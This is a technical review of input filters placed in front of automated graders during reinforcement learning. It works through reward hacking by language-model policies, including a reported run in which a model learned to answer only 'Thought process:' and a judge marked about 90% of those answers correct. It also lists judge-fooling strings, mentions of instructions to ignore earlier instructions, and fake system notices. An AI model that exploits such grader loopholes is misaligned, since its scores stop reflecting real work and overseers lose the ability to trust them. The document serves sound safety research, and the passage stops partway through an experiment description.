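# Input filters inside reinforcement learning: when the filter becomes part of the reward

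## What is an input filter, and where does it sit in training?

An input filter checks a text before an automatic grader scores it, and can reject it. Developers of language models use these filters because some odd strings, such as a lone colon, earn scores they do not deserve. Several of the common filters were first used to defend finished chatbots against hostile users. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by producing outputs and receiving scores for them. The filter's decisions help determine those scores, so they also affect what the model learns.

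### Prompt, output, score, update

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and these determine the probability of every possible output. Reinforcement learning changes these probabilities. The training program takes a prompt, samples one or more outputs from the model, gets a score for each, and adjusts the model's parameters so that outputs like the high-scoring ones become more likely. It repeats this for many prompts. Researchers call the model in training the *policy* and the score the *reward*.

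For some tasks only people can say whether an output is good, and people are too slow to score every sample. Reinforcement learning from human feedback therefore trains a model to score samples in their place. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed labelers four continuations of the same passage and asked which was best. They used the answers to train a *reward model*, a network that reads a text and returns one number, so that the continuation people preferred tends to get the highest number. They then trained the policy using that number as its reward. For two tasks about writing style, 5,000 human comparisons were enough, although the reward model scored two million samples during the policy's training, far more than the labelers saw.

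A policy that chases such a number can drift into text unlike anything the reward model learned from. Ziegler and colleagues held it back with a *KL penalty*, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. The policy maximizes

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where x is the prompt, y the output, r the reward model's score, π the policy, ρ the reference model, and β the strength of the penalty. If the policy makes an output ten times as likely as the reference model does, that output loses about 2.3β. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the penalty its name.

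Mathematics and programming often allow a more direct score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes it, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with a reference answer, or runs the submitted code against tests, and returns 1 or 0. Any rule, program or model that decides whether an answer is correct is a *verifier*. Hand-written rules are strict about form and can miss that "3 hours" and "180 minutes" are the same answer, an example from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025). Developers who want more flexibility use a *judge*, a language model prompted or tuned to grade an output, often against a reference answer. Judges can also return scores or rankings (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026, *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*), but in this kind of training they commonly return a yes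 or no.

Much of the research on filters and verifiers uses one training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and which Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call a cornerstone for scaling up reasoning. GRPO samples a group of outputs for each prompt and compares them with one another. Each output gets an *advantage*, which the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines as

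A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If the verifier accepts one of eight outputs to a hard problem, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the accepted output has an advantage of about 2.65 and the other seven have about −0.38 each. If four of the eight pass on an easier problem, the advantages are +1 and −1. If all eight receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards don't contribute to the update. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that every token in an output gets the same advantage. Standard GRPO puts the KL penalty in the training loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

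The formula doesn't depend on whether the accepted output deserved its reward. The designer has an *intended reward*, such as one for a correct solution, but the training system can only measure a *proxy reward*, such as a judge's approval. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward without achieving what the designer intended. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces it through human feedback, AI feedback and verifiable rewards, since all three use a simpler measure in place of a richer goal.

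### Strings that fool the judge

The case for putting a filter in front of a judge rests largely on findings like those of Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. They gave judges a question, its reference answer, and one of ten worthless responses that a sound judge would always reject. Some responses were a single blank space or punctuation mark. Others were phrases that introduce a solution without giving one: "Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step.", and "Solution" in English, Chinese, Japanese or Spanish.

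On MATH, a set of 5,000 competition-style problems, the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 87.8% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4o accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step." 53.6% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet did well on several sets but accepted a blank space on 57.7% of the MATH problems. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models accepted such non-answers more often than the 7- and 14-billion-parameter ones.

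These judges are now old, and the weakness varies widely between judges. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested 14 such patterns on seven open judges in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. A newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted essentially one of them. The small specialized judge xVerify accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems. Others still accepted several patterns on more than half the problems.

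Zhao and colleagues found the problem in one of their own training runs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge and REINFORCE, a simpler method than GRPO, as the algorithm. During the run, response length fell below 30 tokens and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. They then tested the trained model on 5,000 new questions. Its whole response was "Thought Process:" for 94.26% of them and "Let's solve this problem step by step." for another 3%. The judge still marked about 90% of these responses correct.

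The run had a KL penalty with a starting coefficient β of 0.01. At that strength, an output that the policy has made a million times more likely incurs a penalty of about 0.14, compared with a reward of 1 for an accepted answer (ignoring the run's rescaling of rewards). A penalty that small could hardly have stopped the collapse. A rule that rejects any response consisting only of an opener would have caught nearly everything the finished model produced. It is less clear whether applying that rule from the first step would have saved the run, because the policy would then have learned from different rewards throughout.

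A list of ten forbidden strings would also have missed other strings with similar meanings. Zhao and colleagues searched a collection of 1.5 million short texts for entries close in meaning to the known strings. GPT-4o accepted one of these, "Let's do this step by step.", as an answer to half of the GSM8K problems.

To repair the judge, Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. Two judges fine-tuned on the mixture accepted the ten strings 0.1% and 0.8% of the time on average, and 5.4% in the worst case, although the strings were not in the added data. The smaller judge also agreed with human graders as closely as GPT-4o did. All of these tests used fixed sets of responses, a limit that Gupta and Joshi also note. Zhao and colleagues did not train a policy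 against the repaired judges, so we don't know whether a policy would have found something else that those judges accept.

Removing the question from the judge's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer, also helped in some cases. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's average acceptance of the ten strings fell from 87.6% to zero on GSM8K, but only from 62.3% to 50.1% on a set of open-ended questions, where a judge often needs the question to tell whether two answers agree.

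### Kinds of filter

A filter leaves the judge as it is and controls what reaches it. The oldest idea in this family measures how surprising a text is to a language model. *Perplexity* is

PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

for a text of N tokens, where P is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in twenty, the perplexity would be 20. Fluent prose scores low and random characters score high, so a filter can reject whatever lies above a threshold. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) also tests a windowed version, which scores stretches of the text separately, so that a short burst of gibberish does not disappear into the average of a long, ordinary passage. The setup in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025) has thresholds on both sides: the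 small model GPT-2 computes the perplexity, and the filter flags anything above 100 or below 5. Very low values can be a sign of text that repeats itself.

How often a perplexity filter rejects good text depends on the inputs it receives. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists a low rate of such errors as an advantage of the method, because legitimate user requests are rarely improbable. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) is less favorable, noting that code, web addresses and mathematics naturally have high perplexity. This concern matters more for reinforcement learning, where much of the training consists of mathematics and code. The filter can also miss attacks written in ordinary language. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) found perplexity fairly effective at separating manipulated from clean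 inputs to a judge, but a threshold meant for gibberish should let "Let's solve this problem step by step." through because it is ordinary English.

Pattern and format rules check for particular wording or layout. The rules in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* check for attempts to instruct the judge, such as requests to ignore earlier instructions or mentions of a "maximum score". *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), a system for detecting forged images and text, checks layout. Its policy receives a reward of 0.2 if the output has a reasoning block followed by an answer block and nothing after that, and 0 otherwise.

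Checks for empty or repetitive text are simpler still. OmniVL-Guard counts sequences of three consecutive units and deducts the share that are repeats, so an output with 100 such sequences, only 40 of them distinct, loses 0.6. *ReasonXL* (2026), which trains models to reason in German, French, Italian and Spanish, checks for looping phrases, any single token that makes up more than 15% of the text, and runs of four or more identical characters. Both checks subtract from the reward instead of blocking the output, but the effect in training is much the same.

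When no short rule describes the bad text, developers can train a classifier to detect it. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) uses one such classifier, a ready-made gibberish detector from the LLM-Guard toolkit. A *monitor* is a classifier or judge that flags suspected reward hacking during training, and it acts as a filter when its flags change the reward or the training data. Some monitors are *probes*, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations as it processes the text, rather than its output.

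The last option is to clean the text instead of rejecting it. *Foundational Challenges* describes automatic paraphrasing, in which another model rewords the input before the protected model sees it, in the hope of breaking the exact string an attack depends on. If a paraphraser were placed in front of a judge, the policy would be rewarded for a reworded version of its text.

### After a rejection

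When an output is rejected during training, the system still needs a rule for what the policy should learn from it, which is unnecessary on a fixed test set.

A filter can give a rejected output zero reward, the same as a wrong answer, or a penalty that takes the reward lower. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) gave a fixed reward of −1 to any continuation without a period between its 16th and 24th tokens. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) give negative rewards to outputs that a monitor flags, and also try *dropping* them, or leaving them out of the update. Training for *Gazal-R1* (2025), a medical reasoning model, similarly left outputs cut off at the length limit out of the loss. A penalty pushes the policy away from rejected outputs, while dropping them gives no direct push toward or away from them.

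The system can also *resample*, drawing new outputs until one passes. Ziegler and colleagues did this with the same period rule when they prepared texts for the labelers, who needed only well-formed examples to compare. *Drop the Act* (2026) mixes treatments. It uses a probe to detect performative reasoning, and a rejected output counts as a zero in the group's average but has its own advantage set to zero.

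### Two errors with swapped names

Every filter makes two kinds of mistakes. A *false rejection* is a legitimate output that a filter, monitor or verifier rejects, and a *false acceptance* is a bad output that it lets through or rewards. Researchers usually use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but the meaning of "positive" depends on the checker's job. It means "correct" for a verifier and "caught" for a monitor or perplexity filter.

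| Checker | "False positive" in the papers | "False negative" in the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier or judge that approves answers | false acceptance | false rejection |
| Monitor or filter that flags bad outputs | false rejection | false acceptance |

Two papers from November 2026 use "false positive" for opposite errors, which can easily mislead a reader. Wong and colleagues set their monitors to a false-positive rate of 5% on validation data, so the monitors flag about one legitimate output in twenty. Lyu and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 61% for one judge on "Thought process:", meaning that the judge accepts this worthless string on 61% of the problems.

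There is little direct evidence on filters inside training. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found only seven that had tested, within reinforcement learning, a defence against false acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger. Each of the seven covered one task or a few models. Few of those defences are filters on the text itself, so much of what researchers know comes from format rules, length limits, judges and monitors used in the same position. Researchers want to know whether a filter removes reward hacking or redirects it. Once a filter stops "Thought process:" from earning a reward, the policy may go back to solving problems, or it may move to another output that passes the filter and that the judge still wrongly accepts.

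## How does a filter become part of the reward?

A filter that changes an output's score helps to define the reward. For an idealized policy, we can use algebra to calculate the filter's exact effect, including how much reward hacking remains.

### The combined reward and its optimum

Let F(y) be 1 if the filter rejects the output y and 0 if y passes. Let r(y) be the score from the judge or reward model, and c the penalty for a rejection. The combined reward is

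r_eff(y) = (1 − F(y)) r(y) − F(y) c

An output that passes the filter keeps its score, while a rejected output gets −c, however high its score would have been. With c = 0, a rejected output gets zero reward, as in the reward formula of *Drop the Act*. In the coding runs by Wong and colleagues, a flagged output instead loses a fixed amount from its score, which has the same effect at the optimum if the amount is large.

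The KL penalty enters as before, with weight β and reference model ρ. For one prompt, the policy maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r_eff(y) − β Σ π(y) log [π(y) / ρ(y)]

where the sums run over all outputs and the probabilities must add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short solution. Add a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1) for the constraint, differentiate with respect to each π(y), and set the result to zero:

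r_eff(y) − β (log [π(y) / ρ(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r_eff(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as an update of beliefs, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential as the evidence. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, rewrites the objective as β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). Since a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, π* is the only maximum.

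Now put the filter back in. A passing output has weight ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β), exactly as it would without the filter. A rejected output has weight ρ(y) exp(−c/β), which falls tenfold each time c rises by 2.3β. As c grows, the rejected outputs vanish and the optimum becomes

π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y) / β) / Z_pass if y passes, and 0 if it does not

where Z_pass sums the weights of the passing outputs only. This is the unfiltered optimum conditioned on passing. (At least one passing output must have some probability under the reference model.)

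Training the policy to its unfiltered optimum, then sampling until an output passes the filter, produces the same distribution as training with the filter. Korbak and colleagues describe this kind of resampling as the simplest way to steer a finished model. At the optimum, a filter with a large penalty therefore avoids generating samples that would be discarded, but it doesn't make the surviving outputs any better, because it cannot change the relative probability of two outputs that both pass. If a hack that the filter misses was twice as likely as an honest answer before filtering, it is still twice as likely afterward.

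### Four kinds of output

Suppose each output to a prompt is either an honest answer or a hack, and the filter either accepts or rejects it, which gives four types. The reference model writes honest answers 95% of the time and hacks 5% of the time. The filter wrongly rejects about a quarter of the honest answers because of their style, and it catches four-fifths of the hacks. The judge gives accepted honest answers 0.6 and accepted hacks 1, and rejected outputs get 0. These numbers are illustrative, and they describe the optimum, not the policy after a finite run.

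| Output type | Reference model | Reward without → with filter | β = 0.1, no filter | β = 0.1, filter | β = 0.05, no filter | β = 0.05, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, passes | 70% | 0.6 → 0.6 | 19.0% | 56.1% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Honest, wrongly rejected | 25% | 0.6 → 0 | 6.8% | 0.05% | 0.2% | ~0% |
| Hack, caught | 4% | 1 → 0 | 59.3% | 0.01% | 79.5% | ~0% |
| Hack, missed | 1% | 1 → 1 | 14.8% | 43.8% | 19.9% | 97.7% |
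| **All hacking** | 5% | | 74.2% | 43.8% | 99.4% | 97.7% |

Without the filter, a hack gets 0.4 more reward than an honest answer. With β = 0.1, this difference multiplies the odds of hacking by exp(0.4/0.1), or about 55, which raises the hacking rate from 5% to 74%.

The filter removes the caught hacks almost completely. Their probability moves to the outputs that still earn a reward, in proportion to the probability each already had. The honest passing answers and the missed hack both roughly triple, so the missed hack rises from 15% to 44% although its reward hasn't changed. The ratio of missed hacks to honest passing answers is 0.78 both before and after the filter.

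The honest style that the filter wrongly rejects nearly disappears, falling from 7% to 0.05%. Its reward drops from 0.6 to 0, which divides its weight by exp(6), or about 400. This also increases hacking, because some of the lost probability goes to the hack that the filter misses. If the filter had caught the same hacks and rejected no honest answers, total hacking would have been 36.5% instead of 43.8%.

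The filter divides the odds of hacking by the same factor, about 3.7, at β = 0.1 and β = 0.05, though it seems to do almost nothing at the lower value. Catching four-fifths of the hacks divides the odds by 5, and false rejections undo part of that. At β = 0.1, the odds fall from 2.9:1 to 0.78:1. At β = 0.05, where the hack's advantage is exp(8), or nearly 3,000, they fall from 157:1 to 43:1, which is still 97.7% hacking.

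A larger penalty c would not help in either case. At β = 0.1, rejected outputs already make up less than 0.06% of the total, and even an infinite c could only remove those. The filter does let the designer weaken the KL penalty somewhat further before hacks become the majority, which happens below β ≈ 0.094 with the filter and below β ≈ 0.136 without it.

### When hacks and correct answers earn the same

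In the example, hacks score higher than honest answers. A yes-or-no judge instead gives 1 to everything it accepts, and adding a filter in front of it produces a stricter yes-or-no judge. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) proves that the optimum under such a reward approaches the reference model conditioned on acceptance as β shrinks toward zero. Accepted outputs keep their original proportions because they all have the same exponential factor.

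If all four types in the example earned 1, hacking at the optimum would stay at the reference model's 5% without the filter and fall to 1.4% with it. Weakening the KL penalty would no longer favor the hack.

Such a judge gives no reward for wrong answers, and on a hard prompt most honest attempts are wrong. Suppose the reference model solves a problem once in a thousand samples and writes an opener that the judge accepts, such as "Thought process:", once in a hundred. The optimal policy then produces ten openers for every correct solution. A filter that blocks the opener fixes this, unless another accepted hack is also more common than the correct answer.

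Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, tested whether training preserves these proportions. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 single-digit multiplication problems, a setting small enough to compute the probability of each of the 100 possible answers at every step. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one chosen wrong answer. They kept the number of accepted wrong answers fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

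Before training, the wrong answers made up about 13% of the probability on accepted answers, and the formula predicts that this share will not change. It fell to 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on a single problem. When one wrong answer worked on every problem, the share averaged 16%, though the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%. At three times the learning rate, training clearly amplified the wrong answers, and their share rose by 60 percentage points on average.

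This happens because all the problems share one set of parameters. When the verifier accepts a wrong answer on one problem, that answer becomes more likely on the others too, and when the verifier rejects it, it becomes less likely. When Li and colleagues gave every problem its own parameters, the number of problems sharing the wrong answer no longer mattered. They also found that two repairs to the verifier that removed equally many errors could differ by up to 38 percentage points in the trained model's accuracy. Repairs worked better when they targeted mistakes that the model repeats across prompts. An input filter that rejects a string on every prompt is a repair of this kind, so in a real run it may suppress that string more than the formula predicts, at least if the model tends to write it on many prompts. The experiments used a tiny model doing arithmetic, and the size of the effect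 could be quite different in a large language model.

Dymetman identifies another reason why runs can miss the optimum. A real network cannot represent every distribution, so training optimizes over those it can represent, and the best of these may be very narrow when β is small. In a toy case with five outputs, three of them acceptable, one policy puts 93% of its probability on the acceptable outputs, in the same proportions as the reference model. Another puts 98% on them, but nearly all of that on a single output. For small enough β, the narrow policy scores better on the objective because the extra five percentage points on acceptable outputs outweigh the loss of variety. If the filter misses some hacks, that single output could be one of them.

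Kruszewski and colleagues note that some developers drop the KL penalty. Without it (β = 0), a yes-or-no reward has no unique optimum. A policy that writes one accepted hack every time scores as well as one that solves every problem in varied ways, so the outcome depends on the path training takes. Lyu and colleagues could predict which hack a policy exploits first by combining how often the policy already produces each hack with how often the judge accepts it.

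### The KL penalty as a soft perplexity filter

The KL penalty already discourages strange text. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits it into two parts:

−KL(π ‖ ρ) = H(π) + Σ π(y) log ρ(y)

H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. The policy therefore maximizes the average of

r_eff(y) + β log ρ(y)

plus a bonus of β H(π) for variety. The second term depends only on how likely the reference model finds the text. For an output of N tokens, log ρ(y) equals −N log PPL(y), where PPL is the perplexity that the reference model assigns to the output given the prompt. Every output thus pays a charge of β N log PPL(y), and surprising text pays more. This is a perplexity filter without a threshold, and it's already inside the reward.

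The penalty for departing from the reference model explains the result at β = 0.1 in the four-output example. The missed hack is 70 times less likely than the honest passing answers under the reference model, so its penalty is larger by 0.1 × log 70, or 0.42. This slightly exceeds its extra reward of 0.40, so the honest answers stay slightly ahead. At β = 0.05 the extra penalty is only 0.21, and the hack comes out well ahead.

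The penalty on a single string can be small. At β = 0.01, the starting value in the run that collapsed into "Thought process:", a 20-token string with a perplexity of 20 gets a penalty of 0.60, and a 20-token string of gibberish with a perplexity of 1,000 gets 1.38, a difference of 0.78. The gibberish would practically never appear if both strings earned the same reward, but if it earned 1 and the fluent string earned 0, it would be the more likely of the two despite its larger penalty.

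Short hacks receive an even smaller penalty, because the penalty depends on total surprise rather than the average per token. Three tokens with a perplexity of 100 receive a penalty of 0.14, while a 500-token solution receives 3.47 even at a perplexity of 2. The entropy bonus makes up for much of this difference, because the policy gains by spreading probability over the enormous number of possible long solutions. But the penalty alone does not protect against a short, fairly fluent opener.

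A separate perplexity filter adds several things:

- It has a hard limit. A high enough reward can pay off the KL charge, and if the reference model gives every output some probability, so does the optimum. A rejected output cannot earn the judge's reward at all.
- It can reject text that is too predictable. The KL term always favors text that the reference model finds likely, including repetition, whereas a filter can have a lower threshold as well.
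- It can use another model. If the policy started from a model that already produces a certain kind of odd text, the reference model will not find that text surprising, but an unrelated model might.
- It still works when β is zero.

If the filter computes perplexity with the reference model itself, it adds no new information about the text and only turns a gradual penalty into a sudden one. Like any threshold, it also causes false rejections. A page of unusual but correct mathematics gets a larger KL penalty but can still receive its reward, whereas the filter gives it no reward if its perplexity is above the threshold. Neither the filter nor the KL penalty does much to prevent reward hacks written in fluent text.

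### Over-optimizing a reward model

The same tension between reward and distance appears with reward models trained on human preferences. The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of outputs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Then they optimized policies against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' outputs.

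They used two methods. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept going up. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores followed

R(d) = d (a − b d) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d (a − b log d) for reinforcement learning

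where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), and training past that point makes the policy worse by the gold standard. Larger proxies had a smaller b and a higher peak. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, peaked at almost the same distance.

The KL penalty kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. Gao and colleagues compare its effect to stopping training early, and warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings. Their main experiments used no KL penalty.

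"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" suggests two reasons for the gap between proxy and gold scores. The first is that some of the proxy's errors are noise, so choosing high-scoring outputs partly means choosing ones the proxy overrated by chance. This makes the gains smaller than they look but shouldn't by itself make the gold score fall. The second, which the paper suggests is the main cause of the fall, is that some outputs are unlike anything in the proxy's training data, where its scores stop tracking quality. An input filter can help with the second problem if it recognizes such outputs, but it has no obvious way to tell an overrated answer from a good one when both look ordinary.

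*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these curves to methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. It found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The experiments included a correction for length, a feature that such methods tend to exploit. The correction changed the trade-off between distance and quality but did not reduce over-optimization, and may have made it worse. A length correction is not an input filter, but the result suggests that correcting one visible feature may not be enough to fix a proxy.

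Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of preference data limits the gain. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they prove in a simplified model that the true reward can rise by at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond a K of roughly log(pM), moving further from the reference model risks over-optimization with no more true reward to gain. Data help slowly. If the best achievable gain grows as √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

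Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The √(log M) curve fitted well, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, though plain log M fitted that proxy nearly as well (0.990). They used best-of-n sampling and a direct reweighting of 8,192 samples by exp(r/β), which approximates the optimum derived above. They did not train policies, so their experiments leave out the effects of shared parameters and narrow solutions.

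### When is a reward impossible to hack?

One might hope for a filter good enough to make the combined reward safe under any amount of optimization. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove a theorem that makes this very hard to achieve. They call two reward functions *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains two policies that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

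J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Here J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and switching to a policy with a higher expected proxy reward never lowers the expected intended reward.

A household robot shows how easily this fails. Its owner wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the owner's true reward are unhackable as a pair, at least for a robot that follows a fixed plan. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, then cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms.

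The theorem covers decision processes with finitely many states and actions, in which every state is reachable and the reward depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy reachable from it by sufficiently small changes to the action probabilities. Then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set must be equivalent. A reward is non-trivial if it does not value all the policies equally, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank the policies in the same order.

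Expected reward is a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two such functions increase in different directions, some small change in these frequencies would raise one and lower the other. When every small change is possible, this conflict is absent only if both functions increase in exactly the same direction, in which case they rank all policies the same way.

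Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly deterministic, does not help, because both sets contain open sets. Skalse and colleagues prove, however, that when the set of policies is finite, every reward has some other non-trivial reward that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also requires that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on a single line.

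A language model writing one answer of limited length fits this framework, with each partial text as a state and each next token as an action. When the model can adjust all its probabilities independently, the combined reward r_eff is unhackable only if it is constant or ranks all policies exactly as the intended reward does. For a single prompt, ranking them identically means that r_eff equals a positive multiple of the intended reward plus a constant.

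In the four-output example, suppose the intended reward is 0.6 for both honest types and 0 for both hacks. With the filter, the honest types receive 0.6 and 0, and the hacks receive 0 and 1, so one honest type and one hack break the condition. The missed hack is the obvious problem, since a policy that always writes it earns more reward than one that always writes honest passing answers.

False rejections alone would be enough to break the condition. A policy that always writes the wrongly rejected honest style earns 0 from the filtered reward, though its intended reward is 0.6. A policy that writes caught hacks 90% of the time and honest passing answers 10% of the time earns 0.06 under both rewards, so the filtered reward ranks the worse policy higher. A filter with no errors would satisfy the condition in this example, because the judge scores everything else correctly. It would not do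 so in general, because a filter leaves the scores of passing outputs unchanged, and any pair of them that the judge ranks wrongly stays wrongly ranked.

A real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible outputs, so it can't make every small change independently, and the theorem does not apply to it directly. Some imperfect reward might therefore be unhackable for that network, but this is no reason to think that a particular judge and filter produce such a reward.

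The theorem also doesn't measure how much harm remains. Hackability is a yes-or-no property, and one badly ranked pair of policies is enough to make a reward hackable. At β = 0.1, both rewards in the example are hackable, but the filtered one leads to 44% hacking and the unfiltered one to 74%. If the missed hack had a reference probability of one in a billion instead of 1%, the filtered reward would still be hackable, but the optimal policy would produce the hack less than once in ten million outputs. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They suggest counting only pairs whose true values differ by more than some margin, or weighting pairs by how likely training is to reach them.

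*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition of reward hacking that is closer to what a developer would want to know. Given a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the behavior of some base policy, reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy yields a lower true reward than the base policy gets. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues.

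In the four-output example, the reference model's average intended reward is 0.57, which serves as a baseline for measuring harm. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy averages 0.15 without the filter and 0.34 with it. The filter recovers nearly half of the loss, but the designer would still have done better not to train.

In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk on the same work, Laidlaw says this approach guarantees that the gain in true reward is at least the gain in proxy reward minus a term that grows with the distance from the base policy. This distance is a chi-squared divergence, which increases more sharply than KL when the policy makes rare behavior common. Penalizing it worked better than the usual KL penalty in his experiments, which covered five environments, including one with a reward model trained on human feedback.

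## Why can a filter that does well on a fixed test fail in training?

Developers usually choose a judge or filter by its accuracy on a fixed set of outputs, where a rare error hardly affects the result. Training can make a rare output common if it earns a reward, so the same error can come to dominate a run.

### Fixed proportions and changing ones

Let e(y) be the probability that the judge and filter together accept a wrong output y. A test set contains wrong outputs in fixed proportions D(y), and its false-acceptance rate is

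Σ D(y) e(y)

At step t of training, the rate is instead

Σ πₜ(y) e(y)

where πₜ(y) is the share of y among the policy's wrong outputs at that step. The judge has not changed, but the proportions have, and they shift toward outputs with a high e(y) because those outputs earn rewards.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 wrong outputs, ten of which consist only of an opener like "Thought process:". If the judge accepts nine of those ten and rejects the rest, its false-acceptance rate is 0.09%, low enough for almost any developer. Without those ten outputs in the test set, the rate would be zero. But if the policy's wrong outputs later become almost entirely bare openers, the same judge will accept about 90% of them.

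A filter that does well on a fixed test can fail in training if it makes *systematic errors*, which depend on a feature of the output, such as its opening words. The policy can learn to produce that feature. Random errors do not cause this problem. If a judge accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, whatever their wording, a correct answer gets an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong one gets a. As Gupta and Joshi explain, the difference, 1 − a − b, scales the signal that the policy learns from. A fixed test can measure both rates, but an average error rate does not show whether the errors are random or systematic.

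### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues tested whether developers can tell before training which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit. GRPO can only reinforce a pattern if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They call the expected number of such outputs per training step the pattern's *exposure*:

exposure = N × p × f

Here N is the number of outputs per step, p is the share of the starting policy's outputs that follow the pattern, and f is the judge's false-acceptance rate for that pattern.

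Lyu and colleagues studied 14 patterns, including a lone "{", the word "True", random characters, a fake system notice and "Thought process:". Only 19 of 174,760 outputs sampled from their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, matched any of the patterns, so they trained it to write them. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with each pattern replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the answers. They made three versions of the model and rotated these doses so that every pattern had each dose once. This let them vary how often the policy wrote a pattern without changing how readily a judge accepted it.

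They measured f by giving each judge the planted string as the answer to 471 problems, and p by drawing 4,000 outputs from each fine-tuned model at each of two difficulty levels.

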